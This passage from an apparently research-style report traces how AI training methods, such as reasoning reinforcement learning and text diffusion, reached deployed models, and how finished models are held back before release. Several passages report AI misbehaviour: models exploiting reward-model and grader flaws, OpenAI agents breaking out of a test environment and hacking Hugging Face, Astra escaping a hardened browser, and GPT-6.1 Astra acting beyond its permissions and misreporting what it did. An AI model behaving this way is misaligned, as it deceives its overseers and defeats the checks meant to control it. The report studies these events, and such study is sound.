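3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made the answers that the reward model scored highly more likely.

The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, followed in November 2022, five years and five months after the 2017 paper. The first release of a model trained by all three steps probably came during 2022, and no later than ChatGPT. Customers could use InstructGPT models before March 2022, but Ouyang and colleagues note that these early versions had learned only from the written examples.

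### Chain of thought, STaR and process rewards

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published a paper on chain-of-thought prompting. They put worked examples in the prompt so that the model would write out intermediate steps before its answer. This raised its scores on arithmetic and logic. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it does more computation on a problem when it writes out more steps. In May, other researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt also worked. Neither method changed the model's parameters.

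STaR, published by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in March 2022, turned chain of thought into a training method. A model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. Nobody has to write the reasoning by hand. But the program discards failed attempts, so the model learns nothing from them.

A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In May 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published work on process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

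ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, says o1 applies chain of thought both in training and in use. OpenAI has said that large-scale reinforcement learning produced o1's reasoning, but it hasn't published the algorithm. DeepSeek gave the fullest early account of how such training works in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

### Learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had published in February 2024. For each training question, the model writes several attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer. A program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places.

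GRPO then compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes four attempts, all in the right format, and only one is correct. The rewards for correctness are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct attempt more likely and every token of the others less likely. If three of the four are correct, they get +0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73. Rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones therefore have a strong effect on training.

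If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So it can learn only from questions it already gets right sometimes. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per question. If a model has a 15% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of the 16 will be correct 93% of the time. With a 1% chance per attempt, that falls to 15%, and with a 0.1% chance, to less than 2%.

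For each attempt, training tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

Here ρ is the probability of the attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function limits how much the model can gain by changing ρ in one round, which keeps a few lucky attempts from dominating. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. For R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a loose limit, because a tight one prevented the model from learning from many tokens.

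### The jump in scores

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, the same day and a later version in December. DeepSeek released R1 and the experimental R1-Zero on 20 January 2025.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1, September | o1, December | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% solved) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
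| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 1,444 | 2,029 |

Each company tested its own models, so small differences in scores mean little. But the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models is far too large to come from differences in test settings. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem raised its score only to 13.4%. OpenAI reported that o1's score rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning on each problem.

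The improvement was largest where programs could check the answers. OpenAI's human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some writing tasks, and o1-preview scored only modestly on ARC Prize's puzzles. R1 improved less on software engineering than on mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute this to slow tests, which limited how much reinforcement learning they could do on software engineering tasks.

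### Reasoning without worked examples

R1-Zero is the more informative of DeepSeek's two models for a history of the method. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. DeepSeek instructed the model to reason before answering but not how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

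Its attempts also grew longer. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The team had not rewarded length or self-checking directly, but both increased because attempts with these traits were correct more often. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about step 8,000. However, at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both length and accuracy jumped, so the new limit may explain part of this late increase.

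"Without worked examples" describes only the reinforcement learning. The base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether the model had merely copied o1, Guo and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, which could not have been in the training text because it was held after Qwen2-Math-7B's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. This rules out copying o1, but the model may still have learned from ordinary solutions written by people or earlier models.

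R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek trained the model on several thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning. It later added about 800,000 more, most of them examples of reasoning written by an earlier version of the model. These changes made R1 a much better general assistant but raised its AIME score by only two points. The model's reasoning ability came mostly from reinforcement learning, and the supervised examples made that reasoning usable in a product.

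### Why the step took over two years

The o1-preview model came two years and eight months after chain-of-thought prompting and two and a half years after STaR. There are several possible explanations for this lag, some with better evidence than others.

The best-supported explanation is that earlier base models were too weak. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their attempts became longer but repetitive. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. Qwen2-Math-7B also learned, though, and it had been trained specifically on mathematics, so size isn't the only factor. A model seems to need to solve enough problems at the start to learn from comparing its attempts at the same problem.

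But weak base models probably don't explain the whole wait. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, GPT-4 scored 126.0 in March 2023 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.4, with overlapping error ranges. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which base model it used for o1. If that model was about as strong as GPT-4o, OpenAI may have had a strong enough base model 18 months before o1's release. However, the index measures finished models across many subjects, so it could fail to reflect an improvement in mathematics.

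A shortage of checkable problems is a less likely cause of the lag. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 26,000 mathematics questions, all from competitions held before 2023. This case therefore doesn't fit Wissner-Gross's hypothesis that algorithms go unused until suitable datasets exist. Programming took more preparation because the contest sites didn't publish their test cases, so DeepSeek had to generate its own.

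How easily answers can be checked better explains which abilities improved first. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training because they were too hard to check. For general helpfulness, it used a reward model, as InstructGPT did, but only for the last 400 steps of R1's training. When DeepSeek trained longer with this kind of reward, the language model learned to exploit the reward model's flaws, and its programming scores fell while its reward kept rising.

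Computing cost doesn't seem to have been a barrier for a leading developer. Guo and colleagues report that training R1-Zero and R1, including creating the examples, took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. But the R1 figure excludes the base model and failed experiments, and the first company to attempt something usually has more failures to pay for.

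Developers didn't need GRPO to train reasoning models either. Its main advantage over PPO, the 2017 algorithm used for InstructGPT, is that it doesn't need an extra network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict rewards. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with the usual PPO settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning.

There is little direct evidence that laboratories doubted the approach would work. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* says that combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. This is an investment firm's promotional text, but it suggests that the laboratories wanted the result and didn't know how to get it.

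DeepSeek's failed experiments support that reading. It tried process reward models, but found that reasoning steps were hard to define and harder to judge automatically, and that the model could easily exploit the grader. It also tried tree search, which AlphaGo had used to explore possible moves. But a text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek couldn't train a network to judge unfinished solutions well enough. Rewarding only the final answer was simpler and worked better. This is one company's experience, and OpenAI may have made another method work.

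The failure on small models could also have discouraged people. A laboratory that tested the idea on a small model in 2022 would probably have seen no gain and dropped it. Gundlach and colleagues had raised the possibility that some methods do worse than alternatives in small tests but better in large ones, and this seems to be an example. If so, the doubt came partly from weak base models and shouldn't count as a fully separate cause.

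### How quickly rivals followed

| Milestone | Learning from human preferences | Reasoning trained on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | June 2017 | March 2022 (STaR) |
| Proof at scale | September 2020 (summaries) | September 2024 (o1) |
| First release | 2022, by November at the latest | September 2024 (o1-preview) |
| Flagship use | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
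| Default use | 2023 | About mid-2025 |
| Lag, paper to first release | Up to 5 years 5 months | 2 years 6 months |

When the method reached flagship models is debatable. OpenAI sold o1 as a separate line alongside GPT-4o, whereas Anthropic built reasoning into its main model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If o1 counts as a flagship, the date moves to late 2024. Either way, the method went from first release to default use in under a year.

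The follower lag, the time from one developer's release to a rival's match, was four months between o1-preview and R1. By then a better o1 was out, and R1 roughly matched it on AIME and Codeforces. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview came sooner, in November 2024. It scored 50.0% on AIME, above o1-preview's 44.6%, but only 54.5% on the science questions, where o1-preview scored 73.3%. A single test can therefore make a follower look closer than it is. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, also puts R1 four months behind o1-preview but finds that R1 did not fully catch up. It also finds that open models took over a year to match GPT-4.

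In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points. The lag can be longer for a particular skill than for capabilities overall. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

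*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculates such a lag as the time from the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least as high as an open model to the open model's release. By this method, the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. It scored 51 on another combined index, and GPT-5.4 had been the first closed model to reach that level. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag in months can therefore be short even when the best closed model scores much higher.

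Converting the gap from points into time can also give a longer lag. Epoch AI compares its 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. For planning, four months is a reasonable estimate of how long open models will take to match today's closed models, but it could easily be off by a few months in either direction. Measuring the lag from public release also leaves out any time the leading developer had a finished model before releasing it.

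### Why a slow start can lead to quick imitation

Before o1, a laboratory had to choose among process rewards, tree search and several other approaches without knowing whether any would work. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, partly for what it called "competitive advantage". But its announcement showed that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, that more of it kept improving performance, and roughly how large the gain was. A rival could then justify spending much more on that approach.

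Most of the other pieces already existed. DeepSeek had its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024 and a strong base model, V3, by that December. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took about twelve days on 512 chips. R1 had the same design as V3, so DeepSeek could serve it on the same systems, although each answer was longer.

DeepSeek may also have started before it saw o1. It had used GRPO for mathematics seven months before OpenAI's announcement. Its description of the Qwen2-Math-7B experiment doesn't make clear whether the experiment came before o1 or only the release of the model it used did. If DeepSeek was already working on the same idea, four months understates how long a rival starting from nothing would need.

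R1 made imitation easier still because its reasoning was public. Guo and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate about 800,000 of R1's answers, without any reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0%. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score. A company that wanted a small reasoning model no longer had to repeat the reinforcement learning.

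### When the paper comes after the release

The transformer paper came out before the products based on it, but users had a reasoning model before a paper explained in detail how to train one at full scale. OpenAI announced o1 with results but no training recipe, and DeepSeek published a detailed account of the method four months later. A forecaster who waited for a paper showing that large-scale reinforcement learning on final answers worked would have learned of it after users already had such a model.

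The earlier papers supported a less precise forecast. From STaR and the work on process rewards, a reader in mid-2023 could have predicted that developers would train models to reason at length about problems with checkable answers. She would have had less reason to expect the simple final-answer reward that DeepSeek used, since the most recent of these papers favoured grading every step. She also could not have worked out from them whether the first product would arrive in 2023 or 2026. Lightman, who led the 2023 work on process rewards, was on the team that built o1, but that clue was available only in hindsight.

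## Text diffusion and other methods that stalled or stayed marginal

The methods in the last four sections all reached a leading developer's main models, but most published methods never do. A forecaster also needs to know how likely a new method is to be adopted at all.

### How often a published improvement works elsewhere

The best evidence on that likelihood is a Google study from February 2021, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, by Sharan Narang and colleagues. They rebuilt about fifty transformer variants in one codebase, counting closely related versions separately. The variants included new activation functions, normalisation methods, ways of sharing parameters and replacements for attention. They trained each variant on the same text for the same number of steps, keeping its size or computation close to that of a 223-million-parameter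 baseline. They ran the baseline five times to measure how much scores varied by chance, then fine-tuned the models for language understanding, summarization and question answering.

Most of the variants brought no meaningful improvement. A few helped, including gated activation functions, a simpler normalisation called RMSNorm, mixture of experts, and product key memory, which is a large lookup table inside the network. Most of these were either small changes or ideas first developed in the same codebase, which suggests that many published gains depend on details of the original implementation.

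The study kept the training settings fixed, on the grounds that a useful modification shouldn't need retuning. This may have been unfair to some variants. The models were also small, so a method whose advantage grows with scale could have looked useless. Even so, several modifications that did well in the study were adopted. Meta's first Llama used RMSNorm and a gated activation function two years later, and mixture of experts became the default in 2025. Product key memory also did well but has not reached a flagship model.

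The closest recent counterpart is the 2025 comparison of optimizers by Wen and colleagues, described earlier, in which careful tuning of AdamW removed most of the advantage claimed for other optimizers. Both studies looked at methods that had already attracted some notice, so the failure rate among all papers is probably higher. A forecaster should therefore start by assuming that a published modification has well under a 50% chance of helping in another group's code, before asking when anyone will deploy it.

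### Writing by filling in blanks

Text diffusion is a much larger change than most of those modifications, and more interesting because it works and is sold commercially. Nearly all language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion model learns to repair corrupted text, then writes by starting with fully corrupted text and repairing it in several passes.

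In the simplest version, the damage consists of masks, blank symbols that replace tokens. For each training passage, a program picks a masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, give the training error in this form:

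error = average of (1/t) × (sum over hidden tokens of −log p(token | damaged text))

The factor 1/t compensates for the different numbers of tokens hidden at each masking rate t. In a passage of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 hides about 10 and multiplies their error by 10, while a rate of 0.5 hides about 50 and multiplies their error by 2. BERT was trained similarly but always with about 15% of the tokens hidden, so it never learned to generate text from a fully masked passage.

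To generate text, the model starts with a row of masks and predicts every position at once. The program keeps the model's most confident predictions, leaves the rest masked and runs the model again. Keeping 20 tokens per pass, it finishes 256 tokens in 13 passes, while an autoregressive model needs 256 passes.

A text diffusion model chooses each token without seeing the others it is choosing in the same pass. If the next two words are equally likely to be "San Diego" or "Las Vegas" and the model fills each position independently, half of its attempts will read "San Vegas" or "Las Diego". Keeping only confident predictions reduces these errors. Some models also mask doubtful tokens again so they can retry them. Others start from random tokens instead of masks, which lets any token change in any pass.

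DiffusionGemma, an experimental model that Google released in June 2026, starts from random tokens. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) includes an example in which it and the ordinary Gemma 4 had to state the answer to a calculation before giving their reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps and then had to correct itself. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but it changed the answer to −15 and then to the correct −25 as the reasoning formed in the same block of text.

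For longer texts, most current models write in blocks. DiffusionGemma finishes 256 tokens, adds them to the KV cache and starts the next block.

### When it is faster

To produce one token, a chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. An autoregressive model writing for one user performs only about one operation per byte, so most of the chip's computing capacity goes unused. A diffusion model uses that capacity to work on many positions at once.

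Google measured DiffusionGemma at 1,456 tokens per second on an H100 serving one request. Each pass takes 13.56 milliseconds and completes 19.74 tokens on average. The Gemma 4 model Google made it from generates 204 tokens per second, or 303 with a technique that guesses a few tokens ahead and checks them together. A diffusion pass takes almost three times as long as an ordinary one, partly because 256 tokens together need about 84 of the 128 experts in each layer, while a single token needs eight.

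DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions to complete about 20 tokens, so each finished token takes about 13 times as many position updates as it would in an autoregressive model. With one user, the extra work adds little time because it uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle. On a busy server, an autoregressive model can write for many users each time it reads the parameters, which leaves little idle capacity. In Google's tests, the autoregressive model began to produce more total text at around 32 simultaneous requests, although Google had not yet tuned DiffusionGemma's software for heavier loads. The companies with the largest flagship models run busy cloud services, where DiffusionGemma can cost more to serve, as O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) warn in the launch announcement, *DiffusionGemma*.

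### Two histories of diffusion

Diffusion began with images. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the theory in March 2015, and Jonathan Ho and colleagues published a version that made good pictures in June 2020. In 2022, millions of people began using image generators built on it, such as Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Mass use therefore came seven years after the theory and about two years after the working method.

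Diffusion was harder to apply to text than to images because a token, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly, so researchers had to decide what adding noise to words would mean. D3PM, published by Jacob Austin and colleagues in July 2021, provided a general framework for discrete data such as text. *Discrete Diffusion Models*, a 2026 survey, calls it foundational and notes that it compared several kinds of noise, of which masking proved more stable than more elaborate designs. These diffusion models still predicted text much worse than autoregressive models did, but simpler training methods closed most of that gap at small scale in 2024.

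| Milestone | Image diffusion | Text diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | June 2020 | July 2021 (D3PM) |
| Proof at scale | December 2021 (OpenAI's GLIDE) | February 2025 (LLaDA) |
| First release | April 2022 (DALL-E 2, by invitation) | February 2025 (LLaDA, Mercury) |
| Flagship use | April 2022 (DALL-E 2) | Not reached |
| Default use | About the end of 2022 | Not reached |
| Lag, paper to first release | 1 year 10 months | 3 years 7 months |

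LLaDA, an open-weight model from Chinese researchers, had 8 billion parameters. Mercury, from the American start-up Inception, was the first commercial diffusion language model. Google showed Gemini Diffusion in May 2025. Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, recalls that he measured the preview at 857 tokens per second and that Google announced nothing more about it until DiffusionGemma appeared 13 months later.

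Moonshot and Alibaba tried fixed-state layers in a mid-sized model and moved them to their flagships within nine months. Google has not done the same with diffusion. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag label DiffusionGemma experimental and recommend the standard Gemma 4 for applications that need the highest quality.

By late 2026, more than five years after D3PM, text diffusion had reached first release but not use in a leading developer's flagship model. Inception calls Mercury 3, released in October 2026, its flagship, but Inception is not a leading developer. In *Diffusion at Scale*, Inception reports that the model writes 1,068 tokens per second and performs as well as or better than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the small, fast models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Inception ran the benchmarks itself, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Inception's Mercury 3*. There is a market for speed, though.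 Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports that dozens of businesses use its models in production for search, voice and coding products.

### What the speed costs in quality

Google tested DiffusionGemma against the same-sized Gemma 4 and three other diffusion models (Inception's Mercury 2, LLaDA 2.1 Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion). It turned reasoning on for every model that had the setting.

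| | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 | LLaDA 2.1 Flash | Nemotron Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 69.1 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 82.3 | 75.2 | 68.7 | 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 39.4 | 28.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 77.6 | 82.6 | 77.6 | Not given | Not given |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 303 | 600 | 375 | 49 |

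The speeds come from different machines, and Google measured Mercury 2 through its public service. Some of LLaDA's results also look wrong. Google reports that LLaDA solved 80% of the hard AIME problems but only 45% of GSM8K, a set of school exercises, so the test set-up may not have suited it. The comparison with Gemma 4 is more reliable because DiffusionGemma started from that model's parameters.

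DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time, which helps show where the loss came from. In that mode it scored 84.2 on AIME, so the conversion lowered the score by about four points and writing in parallel lowered it by another fifteen. Writing in parallel also caused most of the loss on GPQA, but on LiveCodeBench most of it came from the conversion. Google trained the model to finish in few passes, and its answers were shorter, which probably lowered the scores further. So these results don't show the best quality that diffusion could achieve at a slower speed.

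A developer could avoid the conversion by training a diffusion model from scratch, but a widely cited study found that masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much training computation as an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 1,700 models and got a ratio of 17.8 using the earlier study's scoring method. That method scores a model on filling in tokens in random order, which no deployed model does. Scoring the same models in the order they actually use lowered the ratio to 12.8. Training in blocks of 32 tokens with an architecture that needs less computation lowered it to 7.8, and using blocks of four tokens lowered it to 3.0. Smaller blocks let a model write fewer tokens at once, so part of the reduction in training computation comes with slower generation.

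On their fitted curves, diffusion's 7.8-fold compute disadvantage would shrink by only about 2% for each tenfold increase in computation, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubled with each such increase. The largest budget used in the fit was 10²⁰ operations, far less than developers use for a leading model, but these results give no reason to expect diffusion to overtake autoregressive training simply because runs get bigger.

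Converting an existing model takes far less training than training one from scratch, and DiffusionGemma needed less than 10% of the original model's training tokens. Easy conversion was a good sign of fast adoption in the section before last, but grouped-query attention and sparse attention kept nearly all of the original model's quality, and DiffusionGemma doesn't.

Kuleshov and colleagues still expect diffusion to matter for more than speed. They argue that generating text faster would let a model reason for longer in the same time and let developers run more reinforcement learning. Kuleshov co-founded Inception, so he has a stake in this. The reinforcement learning argument is weaker than it looks, because developers can generate training attempts in large batches, where DiffusionGemma's speed advantage disappears. The argument for longer reasoning is stronger when a model serves a single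 user who wants a quick answer. The survey acknowledges that nobody has yet trained a diffusion model with as many parameters and as much data and computation as the leading autoregressive models.

### Capsules, neural differential equations and KANs

Three other papers drew far more attention than most of the changes that developers adopted.

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published in October 2017, has thousands of citations. An ordinary unit in a neural network outputs one number, while a capsule outputs several, which form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object is present, and its direction represents properties such as the object's angle. Each capsule predicts the outputs of capsules in the layer above and sends more of its signal to those for which its prediction agrees with other capsules'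 predictions. Hinton hoped this design would let networks recognise objects from new viewpoints with less training data.

The capsule network misclassified only 0.25% of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, seven capsule networks combined misclassified 10.6%, compared with about 3% for the best convolutional networks at the time. In 2019 Inyoung Paik and colleagues found that the routing procedures they tested often did worse than assigning the connections evenly or at random. Routing was also slow because the network repeated it several times for each image. After that, language model developers had little reason to try capsules, especially since attention already gave networks a way to control where information went.

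*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, by Ricky Chen and colleagues, won a best paper award at the NeurIPS conference in 2018 and also has thousands of citations. In many networks, including transformers, each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer before:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ)

Chen and colleagues treated a neural network's layers as a continuous process, dh/dt = f(h, t), and used a standard equation solver to set the number of steps. Training memory no longer grew with the number of steps. On handwritten digits, their network had an error rate of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% for an ordinary network with 0.60 million.

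But the solver often needs more steps as training proceeds, which makes the running time hard to predict. Developers of large transformers save memory more simply by recomputing intermediate results, as FlashAttention does. Language models also benefit from different parameters in each layer. The idea failed in language models but did better in image generation, where later researchers built on its continuous flows, leading to models such as Stable Diffusion 3.

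Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, in April 2024, and their paper drew more than a thousand citations within about a year. An ordinary feed-forward network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and applies the same fixed function in every unit. A KAN replaces each weight with an adjustable curve. Liu and colleagues reported that KANs were more accurate with fewer parameters on small scientific problems, and that a person could read the curves as a formula. They also reported that KANs usually trained about ten times more slowly than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters.

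Three months later, Runpeng Yu and colleagues compared the two designs using the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. Ordinary networks did better on images, text, audio and standard machine learning problems, while KANs kept their lead only in reproducing formulas. All of these tests were small, but they give developers no reason to pay for a large test.

### Refuted, overtaken or still waiting

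These cases ended, or have paused, for different reasons. A method is refuted when fair tests find that its claimed advantage isn't there. That applies to many of the variants Narang and colleagues tested and, on present evidence, to KANs as a general replacement for feed-forward layers. It is overtaken when it works but something else does the same job better or more cheaply, as happened to neural differential equations in language models. Capsules belong partly in each group, since their routing failed its tests and larger ordinary networks became good at recognising objects without it. Text diffusion is still waiting. It does something that autoregressive models can't do as well, and both its training cost and its quality gap could shrink further. (In statistical terms, its lag to flagship use is right-censored.)

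Neural networks were in all three groups at different times. Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early network, in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron can't even learn to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Many researchers thought this refuted neural networks in general, although the proof didn't cover networks with more layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train multilayer networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error.

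Banks used neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s, so the method had a commercial niche, much as Mercury does now. By the early 2000s it looked overtaken by support vector machines, a rival method with a cleaner theory that did as well or better on many standard problems and was easier to train. In 2012, 26 years after the backpropagation paper and 54 years after the perceptron, AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

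A forecaster in 2005 could have dismissed neural networks for sensible reasons and been proved wrong within a decade, because data and computing power grew. Dismissing a stalled method is therefore risky when the obstacle lies outside the method and could change. But one famous success doesn't show that stalled methods usually succeed later.

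## Finished models that are held back before release

DeepSeek's four-month lag behind o1 leaves out the time OpenAI had o1 working before releasing it. Nearly every lag given so far that starts or ends with a release has the same limitation. The release delay is the time between a developer training a model, or showing that it works, and offering it to users. GPT-4's release delay was seven months. For the strongest models of 2026, outsiders can often establish only a minimum delay.

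### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI says it spent six of those months on testing and further training, and that more than 50 outside experts tried to get harmful answers from the model. It reported that the resulting model was 82% less likely to answer requests that broke the company's rules than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

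Part of this work was ordinary product development, such as training the model to follow instructions, but the model had much of its ability early. Bill Gates later described a demonstration in September 2022 at which OpenAI's new model correctly answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from an advanced biology exam. ChatGPT came out two months later with a weaker model, so people who judged the state of the art by ChatGPT that winter were not seeing OpenAI's best model.

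GPT-4 also reached different users at different times. Microsoft put a customised version into Bing search in February 2023 but did not confirm this until March. That month, paying ChatGPT users got GPT-4 with a cap on messages, and developers could join a waiting list. OpenAI opened the model to all paying developers in July. OpenAI had demonstrated image input at launch but did not begin offering it to ChatGPT subscribers until September, about 13 months after training ended.

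### The Olympiad models of 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Three former medallists marked its answers for OpenAI and gave it 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's researchers said they did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, which came out in August, was a different model.

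Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for a version of Gemini Deep Think, whose answers the contest's own coordinators had marked. On 1 August, Google offered subscribers a faster version that reached only bronze level in the company's tests, and gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians. The gold-medal version could spend hours on one problem, which was impractical for an everyday product and presumably expensive.

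In late November, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model with a claimed gold-level score on the same problems. Comparable ability therefore took about four months to reach the public, and it came from a third company. DeepSeek's result is weaker evidence than the two from the summer because the company reported the score itself and solutions to the problems had been online since July.

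### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI would slow the release.

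A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met this standard. In tests by experts, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer.

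Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days". The public version would review code and patch flaws but refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a short program that shows a flaw can be used in an attack. OpenAI first reserved the advanced functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to other defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

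The release delay was at least 27 days, from 7 August to 3 September. It was probably longer, because Astra had to be running before OpenAI could suspect what it was capable of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes restricted use by staff and then wider use within the company, but gives no dates for either.

Holding back a finished model lengthens the wait between its completion and its release. A pause in training delays both dates but does not necessarily lengthen that wait. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that many Astra workloads were still on hold and that the largest planned reinforcement learning run had not begun. OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August.

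### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did more than it had permission to do. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

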